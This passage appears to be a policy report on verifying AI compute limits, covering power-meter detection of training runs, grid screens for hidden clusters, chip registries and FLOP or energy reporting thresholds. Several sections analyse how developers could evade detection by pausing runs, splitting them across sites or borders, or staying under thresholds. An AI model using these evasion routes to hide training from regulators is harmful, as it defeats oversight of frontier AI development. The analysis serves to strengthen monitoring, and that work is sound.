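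Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though only in cooperative settings. One company's records do not cover chips that a developer rents from its competitors or owns.

Governments could also follow the chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could therefore track each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the building for only 15% of them.

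The table shows how much each method depends on the type of training run. The entries on steady power are inferred from how the methods work, because nobody has tested the methods on training that follows surplus power.

| Method | Does the site have to be large? | Does it have to run steadily? | Does the run have to be in one place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, above about 10 MW | No, because buildings and cooling equipment stay in place | No, if each site is large enough |
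| Electricity records | Large compared with other customers | It helps | Only for judging the size of the whole run |
| Fast power meters on site | No | Only for minutes at a time | No, but each site needs a meter |
| Cloud companies' records | No | No | No, if the companies share their records |
| Chip registries | No | No | No |
| Inspections | No | No | No |
| Whistleblowers | It helps, because more people know | No | No |

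### A beat about once a second

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave a first estimate from simulations.

The method uses the regular steps of a training run. In each step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In the simulations, this cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such regular cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing.

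The beat of a real run drifts, since every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use Viterbi tracking, a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research, to follow the beat as it moves:

1. The program cuts a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
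2. In each piece, it measures how strongly power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical strength in that range.
3. It looks for a path from piece to piece that stays on strong frequencies without jumping far between them.
4. It reports training if the path scores above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed.

The score is

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for jumps) ÷ number of pieces

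For each of several amounts of drift, the researchers simulated 200 recordings with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. All the recordings included smaller training jobs in the background. The program detected every large run when the beat drifted moderately and 96% at the largest drift. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady beat but only 23% with moderate drift.

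Those tests used 20 power readings a second. In a separate test, two readings a second still detected nearly all runs, but one a second detected only a third. Each reading must also average power across no more than half a second, or the highs and lows cancel out. The meter can therefore be quite ordinary, as long as it is fast enough and the site operator does not control it.

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a site with no large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the recordings. For each one, they calculate p, roughly the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high. They then convert p into a factor:

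factor = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The program multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording that only just reaches the 1% threshold has a factor of 5, so five in a row trigger it (5⁵ = 3,125). In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide their training, and found that most were caught within a day and that hiding made training much more expensive.

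The main weakness is that all the power data came from a model. Its training half draws on published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The method also detects a regular pattern in power use, which can come from processing a large batch of documents overnight or from smaller training runs that an agreement allows. An alarm would therefore be a reason to ask questions or send an inspector. Until somebody repeats the test with a meter at a working data centre, the 96% is best read as evidence that the idea is sound.

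### Undeclared sites in grid data

A fast meter helps only at a site that the authorities already know about. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether ordinary electricity data could reveal the others. The smallest cluster in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each chip needs about 1 kW, including its share of the server, and cooling adds about 60%:

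16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

That is about as much as 20 American homes use, so the cluster would stand out on a household meter. Parshall's screen for businesses flags those with both a high average load and a load factor (average power divided by peak power) close to one. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a training cluster normally runs around the clock.

About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. Very few of the larger ones draw power steadily. Among 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 492,000 buildings of that size nationwide, the screen would flag about 3,700, a manageable number to visit. A national model of building energy use suggests it would flag fewer than ten. The real figure is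 uncertain because the measured buildings were not a representative sample.

Most of the data already exists. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which can record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In 2018, a utility in Chelan County, Washington, looked for sustained jumps in consumption and identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines. BC Hydro in Canada compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kW.

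A screen won't catch every site, so Parshall also calculates how many random inspections would find at least one site of an undeclared run:

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

N is the number of places the screen can't rule out, S is the number of sites in the run, g is the desired chance of finding at least one site, and d is the chance that a visit to the right place succeeds. The table assumes 16-chip sites, about 235,000 possible places, a 95% chance of success and two years to search.

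| Size of the run | Sites needed | Visits a year if every visit to a site succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The two-year search period assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. If developers had to finish sooner, inspectors would have less time to search but the run would need more sites, and for runs with many sites these two effects roughly cancel out.

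The estimates depend on how well the screen works. When Parshall added the load of a small cluster to data from 804 real meters, a crude test for rising monthly consumption missed 17% to 26% of the clusters it should have found. Misses on that scale would roughly double the number of inspections. Parshall says AI wrote the appendices, where this test appears, so the test's results need independent checking. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own power, and it assumes that the authorities can trust the grid data, which is reasonable within one country but less so between rival countries.

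### What pauses change

Kimpson and colleagues simulated runs that trained all day without stopping, but their method suggests that pauses of several hours would do little harm to detection. Seven hours of midday training contain 84 five-minute recordings, and each would have the same beat as a recording from an uninterrupted run. Power caps slow the training steps a little, but the program can follow a changing beat. Gradual ramps shouldn't matter much either, because the program compares frequencies within each short piece of a recording and ignores slow changes in total power.

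Pauses in training delay the alarm in the day-long test. Each recording without training multiplies the running product by about 0.82 on average, so 17 idle hours would leave it very low. If training then resumed and each recording only just reached the 1% threshold, the alarm would sound after about two and a half hours, well within a seven-hour surplus window. If inspectors instead restarted the count every morning, about half an hour of training would trigger the alarm. With 1,000 sites under watch, daily restarts would cause about one false alarm a day.

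Short windows are harder to monitor. A typical 15-minute spell of curtailment in Texas covers only three recordings. If each contributes a factor of 5, their product is 125, which is too low for an alarm unless evidence accumulates over several spells. But a large training run could hardly use such short windows.

Parshall's screen for constant load is more sensitive to interruptions. A site that drew full power for seven hours a day and nothing for the other 17 would have a load factor of 0.29. If its idle servers kept drawing 30% of full power, the load factor would be 0.5, which is about the same as an ordinary business's and still far below 0.9.

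As Parshall points out, a site that runs half the time does half the computing, so the developer needs twice as many sites to finish the run on schedule. By Parshall's formula, a 10^26 FLOP run would need 262 sites instead of 131, and the number of inspections needed to find one of them would fall from about 2,650 a year to about 1,330.

Starting and stopping also leaves traces, though for small clusters these are visible mainly from nearby meters. Parshall added the load of a 16-chip cluster to recordings from a university campus. At the main supply of a building that used a little over 200 kW, a detector found at least 98% of starts and stops, with no more than 2.5 false alarms a week. Further up the network, where the meter covered about 1 MW of demand, it found only about a fifth of starts, and only in two of the three seasons tested. At the supply to the whole campus, about 5 MW, it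 did no better than chance.

A cluster that was already running when monitoring began would not show up in this kind of test until it stopped or restarted. One that follows surplus power stops and restarts almost every day in season, which gives the detector many more chances. The timing could also help, because grid operators publish nodal prices and an analyst could search for customers whose demand rises whenever the local price falls below zero. The list would include batteries and Bitcoin mines, but a fast meter could then help to pick out training. In Parshall's models, a cryptocurrency mine's power draw has no regular cycle.

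All of this concerns small sites. A frontier cluster of 300 MW draws power equal to about 1% of California's average demand, and its owner must negotiate with the utility for years before connecting it. Switching it on and off every day would make it more conspicuous.

### Several modest sites

When a run is spread over several locations, inspectors may know about every site and still not realise that the sites are training one model.

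Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better multi-site training to let many data centres work together as one. A rule that exempts small data centres could then miss a large training run split among them, so authorities might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Few companies make the chips, and a registry can count them wherever they are.

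Kryś and colleagues raise a similar concern about cloud computing. If one run is split across several cloud companies, each company sees a job that looks too small to report. Investigators could look at how much data the sites exchange and with whom, but the companies would have to share their records. Low-communication training also reduces the traffic between sites, which makes it less useful as evidence. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

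In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by the AI news site *Transformer*, computing governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, and governments could track those companies' chip purchases however many sites they used. Cloud companies also know who rents large amounts of computing. Heim and Pilz expect the fibre between sites to reveal large projects too, but that argument now looks weaker because Google's run across four US regions needed only a few Gbps.

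Their argument about ownership still holds, and Kryś and colleagues largely agree with it. Low-communication training lets a developer arrange its chips differently but does not reduce the number it needs, and a developer that follows surplus power needs more. The run would be harder to recognise from any one electricity bill but easier to spot in a chip registry.

The sites would often be visible to satellites as well. If a developer divided a 300 MW cluster equally among six sites, each would hold about 36,000 accelerators and be five times the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. In the images, each would look like an ordinary mid-sized data centre, and inspectors could learn which model it was training only from the owner's records, the staff or the chips. Sites of about 1 MW, small enough for the surpluses at many Texan nodes, might go undetected, but 300 of them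 would be costly to build and maintain.

Power data might help link sites that are training the same model. In low-communication training, each site's power use has its own rapid rhythm, so a meter could detect training at each site separately. Some versions also pause training at every site while the sites exchange results, and Parshall suggests looking for pauses that coincide. However, nobody has recorded the power use of such a run, and chance matches are common. On neighbouring campus meters, unrelated loads changed at the same moment about twice as often as expected. For sites that follow surplus power, shared starting times would be even weaker evidence, because all customers that buy surplus solar power in one region will tend to start and stop together.

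Reinforcement learning could weaken power monitoring further. Producing attempts took about 80% of the computing in INTELLECT-2. Sites that do only this work run inference, and Kimpson and colleagues designed their test to tell inference apart from training. A fast meter would probably find the beat only at the central cluster that updates the model. Heim, Pilz and others quoted by *Transformer* may be right about pre-training but less so about reinforcement learning, a possibility the article also raises.

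Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for unknown sites is the first part of a monitoring system to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Tracking new chips holds up much better, and if it works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or lowering the size at which clusters must register, though the second option would make monitoring more intrusive. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections can together keep training spread across many sites within reach of regulators.

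### Data from flexible loads

A developer that varies its load in return for money or an earlier grid connection tells the grid operator a lot about its site. The operator can't pay for a 25% cut unless it knows how much power the site would have used and how much it did use. It also needs to know where the site is, because a cut helps only on the right side of a congested line, and it needs a way to send requests and see the response.

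A grid operator with a connection application like those in Texas and power readings like those in the London trial would know a site's owner, location and size, and the hours when it ran.

An ordinary customer of the same size also has a meter and a contract, but its records are less detailed. A standard commercial meter takes thousands of measurements a second but usually stores only the energy used in each 15-minute interval. A site that follows a signal every five minutes needs more frequent records, and how frequent depends on the programme.

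A site's response to power prices also gives a clue to its hardware. Bitcoin machines become unprofitable to run at a much lower power price than new accelerators do. If a site that claims to mine Bitcoin keeps running at $200/MWh, its owner probably has more valuable hardware. Long-term power contracts can make this evidence less clear, so it would justify further investigation but not a conclusion.

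Flexibility data alone can't show that a site is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues' test needs at least 600 readings in five minutes, or two a second, and a programme that records one reading every five minutes averages out the beat. Outside pilot projects, Parshall found no American utility that collects readings from commercial customers more than once a second. Some newer meters could calculate the strength of the beat themselves and send a short summary every few minutes, which existing networks could carry. Adding such a meter would be easiest at a site that already has a data link to the grid operator. The meter would have to measure the computers' power use separately from any large batteries, which smooth the site's demand to help the grid.

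Sites that take power directly from a wind or solar farm need a different check, because some of their electricity never crosses the public grid. The grid operator meters what the farm exports and knows when it has ordered the farm to cut its output. If exports are lower than expected given the weather and those orders, the farm may be supplying a large customer directly.

Utilities collect this information to bill customers and keep the grid stable, and an AI regulator or a foreign inspector would need legal permission to use it. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less than households against searches, but companies may object because a detailed power record shows when they train and for how long. Governments could make access a condition of joining a flexibility programme. That would be easier to justify for a 300 MW campus that wants an earlier connection than for every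 business with a smart meter, and it would cover the sites where frontier training is most likely.

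## Reporting thresholds set in power or energy

Records of power use help an AI regulator only if a law requires somebody to hand them over, and such laws usually apply only above a certain size. A law can measure size in four ways:

- FLOP per model, the total arithmetic used to train it
- computing capacity per cluster, the most operations per second that a group of connected chips could perform
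- installed power per site, in MW
- energy used, in MWh, either by a site in a year or by one training run

A run's FLOP and energy add up as it proceeds, while a site's computing capacity and installed power depend on how much equipment it has. A developer that waits for surplus power needs more chips to finish on time, so its site has more capacity and installed power, although the run takes no more FLOP and only a little more energy. Splitting a run among several sites lowers each site's figure on any measure applied site by site.

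### Thresholds for models

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives the same threshold in the text of 27 July 2026. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

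The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for capability. The European Commission says it should cover models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and that training one costs tens of millions of euros. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks, and it lets the Commission designate individual models with an equivalent impact. The largest training runs now use many times that much compute. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly.

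California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that has trained or started training such a model must publish safety information when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so those models could fall below California's threshold and still exceed the EU's.

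The Commission's guidance on counting FLOP works well for runs that stop and start. A developer can calculate the total from its hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds in use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If the number of working chips changes, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results, so idle hours add nothing. Computing at all sites is added together. When a developer averages several copies of a model, as in low-communication training, the total includes the computing used for every copy. It also includes the computing used to generate any non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. That would probably cover the attempts that remote sites generate for reinforcement learning.

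Under the rules as written, pausing or dividing a training run does not change whether it crosses a FLOP threshold. The weakness is that developers count the FLOPs themselves, and the guidance accepts an error of up to 30%.

The United States also briefly had a threshold for clusters. A 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still considers it a useful precedent because it showed that a government could administer reporting based on compute.

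### Thresholds for sites

Most rules that use power or energy serve grid planning or efficiency.

| Rule | Applies to | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reporting | Sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT power | Efficiency, renewable power, waste heat |
| Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 | Data centres of at least 300 kW | Efficiency, waste heat |
| Texas registration rule of 2024 | Cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW | Grid reliability |
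| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New or expanded sites above 75 MW | Grid connections and emergencies |

The European Commission sets the EU reporting threshold by the power demand of the installed computing equipment, so a site above it has to report even if it runs only on sunny afternoons. DatacenterDynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved* lists what operators send to a central database each year, including floor area, installed power, energy and water use, data volumes and reuse of waste heat. A regulator could not learn from these items which chips a site holds or whether they are training a model. The Commission wanted the data to help it rate data centres and promote renewable power, a more efficient grid and the reuse of waste heat.

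The rating scheme followed in September 2026 with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The scheme also covers flexibility, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). If the labels include flexibility data for each site, they could show which data centres vary their load, but still not why they do so.

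US federal energy surveys are less complete. The EIA collects data on electricity sales from utilities and surveys a sample of commercial buildings, but neither source identifies AI training. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, then dropped the survey after miners sued. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. Statistical agencies usually promise to keep individual answers confidential, so even a complete survey might not help an AI regulator.

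### Energy in the AI Act

The AI Act requires developers to document energy consumption but doesn't use it as a condition for oversight. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include its energy consumption or, if that is unknown, an estimate, which may be based on the computing resources used.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes a *Model Documentation Form* that asks for training energy in MWh to at least two significant figures. Authorities see the answer only if the Commission's AI Office requests it. A developer may enter "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier withholds the information it needs, so a developer that rents its chips could omit the energy figure if it explains what is missing. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI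 Act objectives for energy consumption data* (October 2026) followed an inquiry into general-purpose models and their energy use.

An energy figure calculated from FLOP also can't be used to check the reported FLOP. That check requires metered energy readings. If a developer understates its computing by half and multiplies the result by a standard amount of energy per operation, both figures will be wrong but consistent with each other.

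Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closest to using energy as a trigger, though it sets no threshold in MWh. It lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model individually. One criterion is the amount of training compute, which the Commission may measure in FLOP or infer from a combination of other variables, such as estimated cost, training time and energy consumption. The Commission could therefore cite electricity records in its case against a developer whose FLOP figure looked too low.

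Researchers who include electricity use in AI oversight have given it a similar supporting role. Ansari describes converting a site's consumption into an approximate FLOP figure to check compliance with an international agreement. Parshall's screen for commercial buildings identifies sites to inspect but places no duty on their owners. A legal threshold has to be more exact than a screen because a company needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it.

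### Converting FLOP to energy

To set an energy threshold that matches a FLOP threshold, a regulator has to assume a chip:

energy = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × power per chip

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion. The run then takes

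10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that comes to 98 GWh.

Nvidia's GB200 systems, common in late 2026, have GPUs rated at about 2,500 TFLOP/s in the same 16-bit arithmetic. The 1.7 kW used earlier for these GPUs was an average over quiet and busy hours. The same figures give about 2.4 kW at full load, which is fairer to compare with the H100's 1.4 kW. The GPUs can also use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, and under the EU guidance an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

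| Hardware, at 40% utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Energy | Constant power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | 98 GWh | 41 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 28 million | 67 GWh | 28 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 14 million | 33 GWh | 14 MW |

A regulator that set a 98 GWh threshold based on H100s would miss a run of up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on GB200s, or almost 3 × 10^26 if the run were entirely in 8-bit. Real runs mix 8-bit and higher-precision arithmetic and may not sustain 40% utilisation in 8-bit, so the true figure is probably between the two.

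The result is similar if chip trends continue. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by 40% a year, and at that rate 98 GWh will power 2.7 times as much computing after three years.

The purpose of the threshold determines whether that drift is a problem. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so a fixed FLOP threshold soon covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced. The energy used by the largest runs has grown more slowly, about 3.2-fold a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4), because chips have improved, so an energy threshold would stay closer to the frontier. But the drift is a problem if a regulator worries about a fixed level of capability, because better training methods let developers reach that level with less computing each year, and better chips let them do that computing with less energy.

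A regulator could revise an energy threshold every year, just as the Commission can revise the FLOP threshold, but it would still have to choose one efficiency figure for an industry that uses old and new chips side by side. An energy threshold based on the newest chips would cover some H100 runs that fall below the FLOP threshold, while one based on H100s would miss some runs on newer chips that exceed it.

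### One run, three arrangements

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of just over 10^26 FLOP on H100s in 100 days. If the chips run continuously, the developer needs about 29,000 of them and 41 MW. If they run only when surplus power is available, at the 54% availability from the Fresno County study, the developer needs about 54,000 chips and 76 MW of installed power. The developer could also split those chips among three sites of about 25 MW each.

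The table shows which thresholds each arrangement would cross. The two energy thresholds are invented, and the site figures assume the sites do nothing else that year.

| Threshold | Constant, one site | Interrupted, one site | Interrupted, three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP per model (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP per model (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10^20 operations per second per cluster (former US rule) | No, 0.3 × 10^20 | No, 0.5 × 10^20 | No, 0.2 × 10^20 each |
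| 500 kW per site (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75 MW per site (Texas) | No, 41 MW | Yes, 76 MW | No, 25 MW each |
| 50 GWh per site per year | Yes, 98 GWh | Yes, 98 GWh | No, 33 GWh each |
| 50 GWh per run | Yes, 98 GWh | Yes, 98 GWh | Yes, 98 GWh in total |

An interrupted training run needs a site nearly twice as large as a run with constant power does, so a power threshold is more likely to cover it. Splitting the interrupted run across three sites more than cancels this effect, because each site is then smaller than the single site needed for a run with constant power.

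The energy figures don't include the energy servers use while a run is paused. If idle servers draw 30% of full power and the operator leaves them on, the interrupted run needs about 25 GWh more. An energy threshold is then slightly more likely to cover an interrupted run than an uninterrupted one.

The former US cluster threshold would probably have covered none of the three. It was also loose, because a cluster just below 10^20 operations per second could finish 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Whether a cluster is covered also depends on how a regulator measures peak speed. H100s are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and using that speed would put the interrupted cluster at 1.07 × 10^20 operations per second, just over the threshold.

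The 75 MW result is just as sensitive to small changes. At 55% availability instead of 54%, the interrupted site would need 74 MW and fall below the Texas threshold. Other changes affect the figures much more, as the next table shows.

| Change from the example | Constant, one site | Interrupted, one site | Interrupted, each of three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 MW | 76 MW | 25 MW |
| 30% utilisation | 55 MW | 101 MW | 34 MW |
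| 180 days instead of 100 | 23 MW | 42 MW | 14 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 28 MW | 51 MW | 17 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 14 MW | 26 MW | 9 MW |
| 7.1% availability | 41 MW | 577 MW | 192 MW |

A developer with new chips and six months for training could therefore stay far below 75 MW even at a single site. Availability matters most when it is very low. A developer that computed only in California's negative-priced hours would exceed 75 MW at each site even if it split the work among three, but idle chips would cost too much for this to be practical.

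Lowering the site threshold makes splitting harder. To keep every site below 500 kW, the developer would have to divide the interrupted run among about 150 sites. But a 500 kW threshold also covers many data centres unrelated to AI, and it would still have missed some past training. According to figures that Ansari cites, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, or about 150 kW on average.

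### Smelters, miners and chatbots

Many other customers use as much electricity as a large training run. A typical aluminium smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year and uses 14 MWh per tonne draws about 400 MW, so it would pass 98 GWh in about ten days. A rule can avoid such false alarms by applying only to data centres, as the European rules do. Smelters are easy to recognise, and a developer is unlikely to hide a frontier cluster inside one.

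Cryptocurrency mines are a harder case because they are also buildings full of computers. A 100 MW mine running constantly would use 98 GWh in 41 days. Regulators could exempt mines that hold no AI accelerators, but the exemption should lapse when the hardware at the site changes. IREN's mine in Texas, for example, is now switching partly to AI. If such a mine only had to register once, its entry could be years out of date by the time it started training models.

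Inference causes the most false alarms because it runs on the same chips as training. A 200 MW data centre answering chatbot requests uses 98 GWh in about three weeks. It may be possible to distinguish training from inference using power-meter data, but the evidence so far comes from simulations. A regulator could also ask the owner for its computing records, but the power threshold would then serve only to identify which owners to ask.

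An annual energy threshold for a site has a related problem, because it adds up unconnected work. Each of the three 25 MW sites uses 33 GWh for the run, which is below the 50 GWh threshold. But if a site carries on at the same rate for the rest of the year, it uses about 120 GWh and crosses the threshold. The regulator then knows that the site used a lot of energy, but can't tell whether it went into one large model split across three sites or into many small models.

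### Counting across sites

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run into smaller workloads to avoid oversight. Banks face a similar problem with customers who split a large deposit to stay below a reporting limit. A regulator could respond by adding the workloads together, either by developer or by run.

A developer's total energy use is simple to add up if each site names the company that uses its chips, but leading developers use so much that the total reveals little about any one training run. OpenAI's computing fleet had a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so at full load it would use 98 GWh in just over two days, and most of that energy goes to inference and experiments. A 98 GWh threshold would always cover every leading developer, much as SB 53's revenue test identifies large companies. It could be a reasonable way to decide which companies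 must report, but not which models they must report on.

Counting by run is more precise. The EU's documentation form already has an entry for a model's total training energy across all sites. It would be much more useful if it also had entries for the energy used at each site, with dates, because a regulator could then compare each figure with the site's electricity meter. The meter reading should be at least as high as the declared amount, and the developer would have to explain any large excess over the declared amount. In the split example, each site's owner would have to account for 33 GWh, which is easier to check than a 98 GWh total that doesn't appear on any single electricity bill.

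Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would instead track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. An interrupted run accumulates the same 70 million H100-hours as a constant one, because only working hours count. If a developer divided the run equally among three cloud companies, each would see about 23 million, a third of the total, and a warning at a quarter of the threshold would alert all three. With five companies, each would see only a fifth, and the warning would work only if they shared their figures. The system would not cover a developer that owns its chips.

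### Adding chip counts

A regulator that knows only a site's electricity use has to guess its hardware. A run that used 98 GWh could be as small as 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 30% utilisation, or as large as 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP on GB200s with 8-bit arithmetic. If the regulator knows the site uses H100s with 16-bit arithmetic, and utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the range narrows to 0.75 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. This is ±25% around the midpoint, close to the 30% error the EU already accepts from developers.

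Counting chips without measuring power leads to a different mistake. The interrupted site's 54,000 H100s could perform 1.85 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if they ran continuously. An inspector with only a chip registry might conclude that the developer had done nearly twice as much computing as it actually did. The electricity record would show that the chips were idle almost half the time.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to use both kinds of evidence, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors verify parts of it, and the owner shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. One way to verify the register is to repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They expect this to be difficult between rival states, because neither wants the other to see its code.

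Idle hours are easy to verify in such a register, because a meter on the computers' own supply can show that a 76 MW site drew only a fraction of its full load overnight. A developer that runs its computers when surplus power is available would have many such hours to report.

The two measures could also have different thresholds. Staying below Scher and Thiergart's 5,000 chips per site, or about 7 MW of H100s, would mean spreading the interrupted run over at least 11 sites. A sensible arrangement would use a low limit like this to decide which sites must register their chips and share power records, and keep using FLOP to decide which models carry safety duties. Pausing or splitting a run would then not change these duties, and outsiders would have some evidence to compare with the developer's figures.

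### Runs that cross borders

Site thresholds apply only within the territory that adopts them. If the three 25 MW sites were in Texas, South Australia and Germany, only the German one would report under the EU's data-centre rule. Its report would show a mid-sized data centre that used 33 GWh for the run, but would not link it to the other two sites. The Texas site would not count as a large load under the 75 MW rules.

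The AI Act handles this case better because its duties apply to the model. A developer that puts a model on the European market must count all the compute used to train it, wherever the chips are, and document the energy used on the same basis. The Commission would still have trouble checking the figures for training outside Europe, since it can't order a Texan utility to hand over meter readings. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also wouldn't apply to a model the developer never put on the European market.

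This gap would be more serious for an international agreement with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because each government could see only its own third of the run. Governments would need to exchange chip-hours or site-level energy figures, and to agree on how to convert between energy and FLOP before using them. Depending on which of the chips in this section is used, 10^26 FLOP can take 98 GWh or 33 GWh. Two states that each assumed the chip most favourable to themselves could use the same meter reading and reach estimates of the training done that differ threefold.
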